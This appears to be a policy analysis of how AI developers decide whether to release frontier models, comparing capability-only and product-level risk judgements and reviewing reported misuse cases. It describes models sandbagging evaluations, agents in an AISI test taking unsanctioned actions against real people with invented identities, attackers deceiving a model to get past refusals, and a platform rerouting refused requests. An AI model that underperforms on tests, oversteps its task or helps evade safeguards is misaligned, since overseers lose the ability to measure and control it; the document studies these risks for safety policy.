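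A developer cannot try every way of drawing out a model's abilities, just as it cannot try every jailbreak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how scores change when models get more computing power for each task. Its testers also condensed long records so that the models could keep going, and let them resubmit answers. They still called their results a conservative lower bound, because they had used one simple software set-up and none of the more elaborate search strategies. Bowen and colleagues accept that capability testing is incomplete, and recommend treating its results as lower bounds too and leaving a margin for error.

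The result can also go out of date, because users may get better tools or pay for more computing power per question even if the model's weights stay the same. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's policy a score of only 25% for how well it explains its allowance for such improvements. It adds that these improvements are much easier to scale up in reasoning models, which often do better by working for longer.

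#### Models that underperform on tests

Another problem is sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual when testers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their deployment. It also quotes reasoning from a test of OpenAI's o3, in which the model considered whether it was being tested. These were experimental settings, so they don't show that any developer has released a dangerous model because of sandbagging, but the report warns that a dangerous ability could go undetected until the model is in use.

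*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that someone might deliberately train a model to fail such tests. It turns detection into a contest. One team trains five models, some of which underperform on certain tests, while the others are benign or decoys. The other team has to identify the sandbagging models, and may compare all five with a weaker model known to be benign, examine their internal workings or retrain them. These methods need far more access than an outside evaluator normally gets. Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect sandbagging, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed.

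A capability-only rule could make sandbagging worse. A high score would always block release, and models underperformed in the experiments under a similar condition. Staff who want to sell the model would also have a reason not to search very hard for dangerous abilities.

#### "Cannot rule out"

Developers often cannot rule out dangerous abilities in the most capable models, as with Claude Opus 4 and Astra. Stein-Perlman reported in August 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. Until three months earlier, AI companies had said their models did not have such capabilities.

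He argued at the time that the companies' test reports did not support those earlier denials. Leading models already outscored almost all expert virologists on questions in the experts' own specialties. If he is right, the inability argument was weak even when it was the industry's main reason for releasing models.

### What a jailbreak cannot unlock

Despite these doubts, a capability finding, unlike a safeguard finding, does not depend on how well users can evade filters. If a model truly lacks an ability, a user who gets past every filter still can't obtain it. But one new jailbreak can make a safeguard finding false overnight without any change to the model, because anyone who learns of the jailbreak can use it.

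A capability finding depends on how skilled users are at getting good work out of the model, but the developer has an advantage over them. It can remove the refusals, retrain the model and spend more on computing than almost any outsider, so it will often find an ability before its customers do. With filters, by contrast, an attacker needs only one gap that the developer overlooked. Ordinary customers and researchers also tend to publish better ways of using a model, which the developer can then test, whereas people who find jailbreaks may keep them secret.

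Thorough testing that shows a model falls far short of a capability threshold is a safer basis for release than a strong set of filters. The advantage shrinks as the model gets closer to the threshold, and eventually the filters can become the safer basis.

In the invented example of 20 attackers a year, a dangerous model added 0.56 expected successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.09 with them. Suppose a developer releases another model without safeguards because tests found no dangerous ability, but there is a 20% chance that the tests missed an ability as great as the first model's. This release adds 0.2 × 0.56, or about 0.11, expected successful attacks a year, which is more than the dangerous model adds with safeguards. With a 5% chance of a mistake, it would add only about 0.03. The two releases are equally risky when the chance of a mistake is about 17%.

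The safeguard figure could be wrong too. If there is a 10% chance that a universal jailbreak works all year, the guarded model's figure rises to 0.135, and the two releases are equally risky when the chance of a capability mistake is about 24%. Which release is safer therefore depends on how likely each finding is to be wrong. The safest choice in the example is to put the safeguards on the apparently harmless model as well, which cuts its figure from 0.11 to about 0.02 if they work as tested. Even someone who trusts only capability findings has a reason to want safeguards, because they limit the damage if a capability finding is wrong.

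### What would a capability-only rule require?

Taken literally, the argument rules out any public release above the threshold. If it also covers models that might be above the threshold, it would have blocked Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4. Stein-Perlman lists all five as models whose developers had acknowledged possible dangerous capabilities by August 2025. Companies release more capable models every few months, so the rule could soon become a lasting ban on selling the newest ones to the public. A supporter might accept such a ban, and would at least avoid disputes about whether a filter is strong enough.

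A less strict policy would release the model only to selected users. This is more practical, but it is inconsistent with the strict argument, because selecting users is itself a safeguard.

A consistent version of the capability-only view, and perhaps the most defensible, is to credit access controls but not filters. A developer can know who its 50 partners are, check what they do and hold them to a contract. This greatly reduces the chance that a determined adversary has access, so the ability to bypass a filter matters less. However, the government's doubts about Anthropic's Mythos partners show that vetting can also be disputed.

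### The decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic came closest to this policy on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and declined to sell it to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's cyber skills, which worked even against major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems.

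Members of Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the model to cloud customers only as part of that programme.

Anthropic acted as a capability-only rule would suggest, but for different reasons. According to the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision. Anthropic also counted its safeguards as reducing the risk from chemical and biological weapons, as usual. The company found it "hard to be confident" whether the model had crossed the threshold for known weapons. It applied classifiers, controlled who could be exempt from them, and judged the remaining risk very low but not negligible.

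Anthropic also meant to release comparable models later. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes the company's eventual goal of letting users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale", and the system card mentions work on the necessary safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with cyber classifiers. The April decision therefore better supports holding a model back until its safeguards are ready than never relying on safeguards to justify a release.

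#### How sure was Anthropic of the model's abilities?

In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges limits to its capability findings. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objective tests that they could no longer measure how capable it was. Anthropic had to rely more on past trends, which it calls noisy, and on its staff's impressions, which it calls subjective. Late in the evaluation, it also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

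Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its higher weapons threshold, which concerns helping expert-backed teams with new weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In one trial, people with biology doctorates used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model working with software tools. Experts consistently produced largely feasible plans.

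That is useful evidence, but the conclusion also depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such teams "significant help" by making them generally more productive. It argued that this was not the danger the threshold was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. The interpretation is reasonable, but a company that relied only on capability findings would have as much room for judgement as one that had to decide whether its filters were good enough.

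### How much proof should safeguards need?

Raw capability could instead determine how much proof the safeguards need, which is a middle position between relying only on capability findings and trusting any tested safeguard. Developers' policies already work roughly this way. In the policies METR compares, reaching a capability threshold triggers stronger protection. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at the US Military Academy at West Point, treats capability as the upper limit of the threat and a model's willingness to cooperate as the critical variable within that limit. It questions whether a model with dangerous abilities and weak guardrails should be released at all.

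The idea can be made more exact. If *H* is the uplift from the unguarded model and *T* is the most uplift the developer will accept, the safeguards must remove at least this share of it:

1 − T/H

Suppose that *T* is 0.05 expected successful attacks a year, and leave aside theft of the weights.

| Uplift without safeguards (expected successes a year) | Share that safeguards must remove |
|---|---|
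| 0.04 | None |
| 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.56 | 91% |
| 5.6 | 99.1% |

The safeguards in the invented example removed about 83% of the uplift. That would be enough for a model that adds up to 0.30 successes without safeguards, but not for the one that adds 0.56. If testers can only place a model's uplift between 0.10 and 0.56, a cautious developer would demand safeguards that remove 91%. In practice, then, saying that the company "cannot rule out" a threshold means that the safeguards must be good enough for a model above it.

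This makes one of Anthropic's current practices questionable. According to the system card, when safeguards already keep the risk low, the company may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer is "less load-bearing". But a developer needs a good estimate of how dangerous the model's capabilities are to know how strong the safeguards must be.

The larger weakness is that developers rarely state how much evidence is enough. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticizes OpenAI for never publishing the standard it applies to Critical capabilities, and warns that safeguards could hold for a few months and then fail against a much more capable model. When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it described in general terms what the safeguards had to achieve. Publishing the required level of evidence before the tests would make it much harder to adjust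 that level to fit the results.

The evidence required also grows quickly with capability. If a model provides ten times the uplift, its safeguards must fail a tenth as often to keep the risk the same, and rarer failures take many more tests to find. At some level of capability, no feasible test could show that a public product's safeguards are strong enough, and the developer should then withhold the model, as the capability-only rule requires.

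## Should risk be judged at the level of the deployed product?

One view is that risk should be judged at the level of the product, meaning the model together with its users, tools and safeguards. A model does harm only when someone uses it, and how much harm it does depends on who can reach it, what the interface lets them do, who monitors them and what they could use instead. Under a capability-only rule, a model counts as equally dangerous wherever it runs.

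A capability-only rule has to give the same answer for two products that run the same model, even if their risks differ. In the invented example of 20 attackers a year, the unguarded model adds 0.56 expected successful attacks if all 20 can use it. If the developer sells it to the public, its safeguards have to remove 91% of the uplift to meet the limit of 0.05. Suppose instead that a hospital runs the model for its own staff, and only one of the 20 attackers works there. The model then adds about 0.028, which is below the limit even without filters.

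Developers already judge risk at the level of the deployed product. In the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for programming, OpenAI published the results of tests for forbidden content in ordinary conversation, but said they did not reflect the real risk because it would not offer the model as a general chatbot. It still rated the model High in biology and applied the matching safeguards. Anthropic relied on similar reasoning when it sold one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change their safety frameworks, records a policy on high-risk models changing from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations", provided the developer had validated the mitigations.

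### Why a model cannot recognise misuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that whether a request is misuse usually depends on its context, which an attacker can hide from the model. The model then has to either help some attackers or refuse many honest users.

Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, where a criminal's emails trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model doesn't have access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write emails in general. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, and a propagandist could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context later.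 Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

The essay concludes that the main defences belong where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. The essay accepts a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. It originally included sexual images of adults made without their consent, but a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, because that inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write any emails would.

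That concession weakens the essay's argument as it applies to biology. The essay treats refusing all bioengineering requests as an absurd result, but Anthropic came close to it when it blocked most biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5. A developer can make up for missing context by blocking a whole subject if it accepts that honest users will be blocked too. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues that some protections work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

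The argument also gives only limited support to filters, because a classifier that reads one conversation is missing much of the same context that the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor had more confidence in reviews of past records, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may already know of an attack. But they noted that developers had published little evidence on how well such reviews worked, and Anthropic later relied less on its own reviews.

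The essay still recommended testing models' raw capabilities, to warn defenders about what attackers will soon be able to do. It said outsiders should run these tests, because a developer that finds its model useful for hacking, and has no way to prevent that use, would have to admit it was knowingly releasing such a model.

### How to measure marginal risk

A product-level judgement has to compare the product with something. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a chosen baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating it:

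1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without the model.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk beyond what those defences can handle.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with the same kind of model.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

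The paper applies these steps to two threats from open-weight models, one of which is automated searching for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders used similar tools, layered their protection and paid people to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, as they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models and expected these models to help defenders too.

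The other threat is fake sexual images of real people. These existed before open models, and one automated service on the Telegram messaging app had produced more than 100,000 of them. But open models let people without expertise make such images of a particular person, sometimes on a phone, and attackers had already done this. Although social media companies could remove the images, nobody could recall the models. The paper found considerable marginal risk from this threat. It also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps of their analysis incomplete, which helps explain why researchers reached different conclusions about open models.

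The cybersecurity verdict has not held up well, because it assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. By September 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported that an open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks without human help. An estimate of marginal risk therefore becomes outdated when its baseline or its assumptions about the model do. The steps are still useful because they show which assumption failed.

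Added harm should be expressed as an absolute number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. Heart attacks kill far more people, so a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be much worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Even a sound estimate does not settle whether to release the model, since Kapoor and colleagues did not weigh the added risk against the benefits and could not include threats that nobody had thought of.

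### Less capable models can add more risk

Henry Papadatos of SaferAI summarized the product-level view when his group tested GLM-5.2: "The frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 was slightly less capable than the leading closed models but refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

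In the invented example, the guarded model adds 0.09 expected successful attacks a year. An open model with half the guarded model's uplift before safeguards would add 0.28, about three times as much. Rules that apply only to the most capable models can therefore miss releases that are more dangerous than the ones they cover. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk, for instance, reportedly covered certain closed models but no open ones.

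Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, make a similar case against GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against guarded Claude models. They concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, although the model also helps defenders. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and the failure of these attacks against Claude is weak evidence of what a skilled tester could do to it. Z.ai's decision to publish the weights probably mattered more than the quality of the model's refusals, because users who have the weights can remove the refusals.

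### Can many small steps add up to a large risk?

The usual objection to using marginal risk is that the baseline moves. If a developer compares each release with the previous one, every release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. For example, if the limit is 0.05 expected successful attacks a year and each new model adds 0.04 to what its predecessor made possible, every model is within the limit, but two releases together add 0.08.

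| Release | Added risk compared with the previous release | Added risk compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5th | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 14th | 0.04 | 0.56 |

All 14 releases meet the limit if the developer compares each one with the release before it, but by the last release the total increase is more than 11 times the limit. With a baseline of no AI, the second release would already have exceeded the limit.

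The essay *Marginal risk is BS* points out that a developer could also get a dangerous model past the limit by releasing it in smaller steps. By its calculation, ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month together raise it by 10%.

The essay also estimated that, with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk would be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A commenter replied that it could be far smaller. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making that AI safe, and the first to build one decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three. The author accepted that the estimate was too simple. But the example makes marginal risk look like an even worse guide to total danger, because the third developer could truthfully say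 that it added less than three percentage points to the risk.

#### Comparing a model with its competitors

Competitors' models are a particularly risky baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks refer to comparisons with competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI's clause about lowering its requirements is one example. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause, but committed the company to press for US regulation if it used it. Meta counts a model as critical only if an attack could not happen without that particular model.

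The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can switch to a competitor's unguarded model. Williams and colleagues reply that the developer first has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and companies find both hard to judge even for their own models. Total risk can also rise when a second company lowers its protection, because more people then have access to a weakly guarded model and an attacker may combine two models with different strengths. One careless release could lead several companies to lower their safeguards at once.

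European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes their rule, known by the French initials GAMAB, that a new system must add no more risk than the existing state of the art. Under this rule, a safer train raises the standard for the next one, but an AI developer that adjusts to its least careful competitor lowers the standard. A new train also often replaces an old one, while a new AI model may just add to the tools attackers already have.

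#### A fixed baseline or a cap

One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates risk without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates how much risk the models add. Similarly, Anthropic uses 2023 tools as its baseline for weapons risks. With a fixed baseline, the risk added by earlier releases still counts. This doesn't help with the risk of an AI system escaping human control, because that risk has no earlier level to compare with.

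But a developer can't use a fixed baseline to work out what withholding a model would achieve. Suppose an open model already adds 0.56 expected successful attacks a year, and a company is considering releasing an equally capable one. Measured against a 2023 baseline, the new model looks very dangerous, but withholding it might prevent almost no attacks, since attackers can download the existing one.

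Developers should therefore report both comparisons. Comparing the model with current tools estimates what withholding it would prevent, and comparing it with a fixed year shows how much the danger has grown. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that developers state their baseline clearly and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

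Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks uses only current tools as its baseline. That is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the scale would be misleading as a measure of safety over time, because ratings could fall while attackers became more capable.

A cap on total risk would address the objection more directly. It would need a common unit, such as expected annual harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates this from companies' own cyber thresholds, though the inputs are the paper's illustrative guesses. Someone would also have to divide the permitted risk among developers, because one company can't keep the total below the cap if its competitors ignore it.

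Caution matters most for open releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially. A developer of closed models can still withdraw its last few releases if it finds that total risk has grown too large, but a developer of open models can't.

### Uses outside the guarded product

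A product-level judgement covers only the product assessed. If OpenAI put GPT-5.2-Codex into a general chatbot, the conversation tests it had set aside would become relevant. New tools can matter as much, since a model that only explains an attack may be able to carry one out once it can run software. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model, because a comparison at release does not establish how much harm can follow.

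Other companies may also sell access to an open-weight model, with weaker filters than the developer's or none. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This requirement would still not cover people who run a copy privately. Assessing the risk of the developer's own chatbot is therefore almost worthless for judging the risk of releasing an open-weight model.

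Developers' staff, selected partners and outside testers may use a closed model without the public product's safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in such a setting, in which AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Across ten of the runs, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

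In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access, so the results don't show how the public products behave. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI does not yet know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

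The incident is still a problem for judging risk only at the product level. A sound safety case for Fable 5 would not cover these runs, even though Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Partners who use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards are also closer to AISI's conditions in that respect than Fable 5's customers are. The agents caused the trouble while pursuing a task that AISI had given them, so nobody had to hide a malicious purpose from the model. A model's tendencies matter much more when it acts on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor limited their main argument to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents.

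A developer should therefore judge each way of using the model separately, and add up the risks. Uses without safeguards may involve far fewer people, but they can also have weaker monitoring. AISI's general security system detected the agents only after the fact, because AISI had no dedicated live monitoring for the test. AISI is now adding such monitoring and tightening limits on internet access.

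### When do the two views lead to the same decision?

The product-level and capability-only views often agree, especially when a model is harmless or its safeguards are poor. The table assumes that the developer's evidence is sound.

| Proposed release | Capability-only view | Product-level view |
|---|---|---|
| A model far below the threshold | Release | Release |
| A closed model above the threshold, with weak safeguards | Withhold | Withhold |
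| A closed model above the threshold, with strong safeguards and secure weights | Withhold | Release |
| An open-weight model above the threshold, with no equal available | Withhold | Withhold |
| An open-weight model above the threshold, with an equal already available | Withhold | Depends on the baseline |
| A model just below the threshold, with no safeguards and many users | Release | May need safeguards first |

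If a developer publishes a model's weights, the two views lead to similar conclusions, because the product then includes every altered copy and its risk depends mainly on the model's raw capability. The views differ again if an equally capable open model already exists, because a comparison with current tools might favour release but a comparison with those available in 2023 would not.

The last row matters because the capability-only view is not always the stricter one. A model just below the capability threshold still poses some risk. If a very large number of people can use such a model, a product-level assessment might require filters that a capability-only rule would not.

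Both views are about public release, and neither resolves how a company should handle dangerous models internally. A company that withheld every dangerous model from the public could still use those models itself. It would also have to measure their raw capability, and AISI's agents got out of control during such a measurement.

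## What has misuse of deployed models shown?

The capability-only and product-level views both depend on predictions about how people will misuse a model. Developers also have records of what some users did, and since late 2025 they and journalists have made a few public. None of the cases below ended in a known biological attack. In most of them, safeguards delayed misuse, exposed it or pushed it towards other models, but did not stop it altogether.

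Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest account of such misuse. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most involved hacking, surveillance, fraud or propaganda, but five involved biological research that could support weapons development. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

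### Five cases of biological research

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned research that could make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination worried Anthropic's staff enough to investigate further, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

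One platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. It hid its users' locations and sent their requests through a service that kept no record of the content. When Claude would refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, helped take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed governments and other developers.

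The classifier had blocked the original request and led staff to the platform, but the operator returned under new identities within days of the ban. The operator then improved the rerouting and tested whether it sent a more permissive model the requests that Claude normally refused. Claude wrote much of the code, which the operator had described as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit its written results.

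In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Such research could help scientists recognise a natural pandemic strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were among Anthropic's weakest models and had lighter safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the classifiers on its stronger models had forced the researcher to use these, though their lower price may also have been a reason. It judged the uplift to be limited, mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. If that is right, the safeguards reduced the quality of the help but did not prevent it. This protection will last only as long as the models with lighter safeguards remain too weak to be dangerous.

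The biology classifiers did little in the other three cases. In one, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier let the requests through because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same findings could help someone strengthen one.

The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, and described their aims as largely medical. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so it let through most of the work by these specialists, who were studying new compounds. The company banned them in May 2026 for using Claude from countries it does not serve.

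Anthropic concluded from these cases that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through vetted access, because a classifier cannot reliably detect an expert's intent.

### Did these researchers intend harm?

Anthropic could not establish that any of the researchers intended harm. It described them as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk. Outsiders therefore cannot check how Anthropic interpreted the cases.

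Some of the researchers' behaviour looks suspicious. One told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins only vaguely in progress reports. But scientists often keep unpublished work confidential, and anyone using Claude from a prohibited country has a reason to hide. A researcher's own intentions may also be a poor guide to a project's purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

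Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for harm as well as benefit. These results cannot be used to estimate the rate of misuse among Claude's users because Anthropic searched only a selected group.

Press accounts overstated the evidence. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic had used those words about its evaluations. Anthropic presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were evading its controls, and said they did not show that Claude was bringing a biological threat closer.

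### A state espionage campaign

The evidence of harmful intent is much clearer in cybersecurity. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, which it made public that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the case in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*.

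The group got past Claude's refusals by deceiving it about the purpose of the work. Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity, but only after Claude had helped. Claude's share of the work doesn't show how much uplift it gave, since a state agency could have assigned its own hackers to the same tasks. Claude probably saved the group a great deal of labour, which would have let the group attack more targets at once.

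Stopping this group did not keep others from using its approach. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, and anyone could download tools that reproduced much of it. One hacking group, which Anthropic linked to Russian intelligence, used AI to rebuild its malware automatically whenever security products detected it.

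Account checks also failed in several cases because attackers used other people's accounts. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. The traffic appeared to come from the keys' real owners, so an identity check at sign-up would not have helped. Other controls held against a criminal group that tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model.

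Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing spying software, but its safeguards were less consistent when a request's purpose was harder to recognise. The user still built working components. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests may therefore be a poor guide to whether someone can finish a project.

### ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons

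In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons (summarised in Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*). OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the requests were about poisons. According to the Journal's sources, specialists who later reviewed the conversations judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some instructions were simple enough for a high school student to follow.

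Refusal training failed in these conversations. According to the Romanian news article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, one user received detailed information about a poison and then mentioned wanting to kill their parents. The Journal could not tell whether the users wanted to hurt anyone or were testing the chatbot. OpenAI later banned the users but did not notify the authorities, and a ban alone could not protect the parents if the threat was real.

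OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and that it reports conversations to the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law generally lets the company decide whether to make such a report. A spokesperson also said that OpenAI's safeguards had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. Users had asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions.

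The Journal also reported that executives told OpenAI's staff the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the release.

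These conversations are good evidence that the safeguards sometimes failed, but weaker evidence of uplift. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices struggled with practical work even with weeks of help from AI. Pearl also doubts that AI made the difference for members of Boko Haram, who reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. A good book on motorcycles would probably have helped them too. But a user trying to make a simple poison might lack only a clear explanation.

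### Where do blocked users go?

Safeguards on one model can move misuse to another. The chikungunya platform switched models automatically, so its users barely had to notice that Claude had refused. According to Anthropic, Z.ai also switched models before it released GLM-5.3. Its staff tried to copy Claude Fable 5's hacking abilities by training their own model on its answers, but the cyber safeguards made the results so poor that they gave up. They then turned to another American developer's leading model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers, because they thought these two models had weaker safeguards.

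Anthropic competes with both companies, so it has a stake in this account. If the account is accurate, Fable 5's safeguards protected that model but did not stop Z.ai from seeking the same abilities elsewhere. GLM-5.3 later proved skilled at hacking, though it is unclear how much the copying contributed.

The value of blocking a request depends on the next best model the person can use. Suppose Claude would raise someone's chance of carrying out an attack by 10 percentage points. If it refuses and they switch to a model that raises the chance by 4 points, the refusal has prevented 6 points of uplift. If the other model is equally helpful, the refusal has prevented none, though the person may have lost time finding that model. A developer that counts every blocked request as a prevented harm will overestimate what its safeguards achieve.

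Bans can also come too late, after users have built tools that no longer need the model. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for weapons, and Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group's test of a guided rocket appears to have failed, but by the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude. A contractor in Mali used Claude to develop a mass surveillance system that ran on local computers with a different model. Banning the contractor stopped further development with Claude but did not shut down the system.

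A developer can still give its safeguards some credit for delaying or diverting misuse. A block can also reveal people nobody was looking for, as it did with the chikungunya platform. But to claim in a safety case that its safeguards would prevent an attack, the developer needs evidence that the attacker could not return, use another model or finish with the help already received.

### What incident reports leave out

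Developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic described its cases as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical misuse. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic published the report while planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after a researcher announced his resignation over safety concerns. Anthropic had reasons to look vigilant and to argue for vetted access, which it already offered. But it also disclosed that a banned operator had returned and that Claude had written code to get around its own refusals. Anthropic would probably have left those details out if it had written the report only to impress investors.

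Journalists made the ChatGPT conversations widely known, relying partly on current and former employees of AI companies. A company's voluntary reports can therefore omit misuse it already knows about.

Reports of misuse cannot include misuse that nobody detected. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it had caught 90% of such accounts, it would have missed about 92, compared with more than 1,900 if it had caught 30%. Either rate is consistent with the same 832 bans, and a rise in bans could mean more misuse or better detection.

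Anthropic found that none of the malicious cyber activity in its September report involved Fable or Mythos models, but this finding is hard to interpret for the same reason. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers away, or some attackers may have gone undetected. Fable 5 had also been publicly available for only about two of the nine months the report covered.

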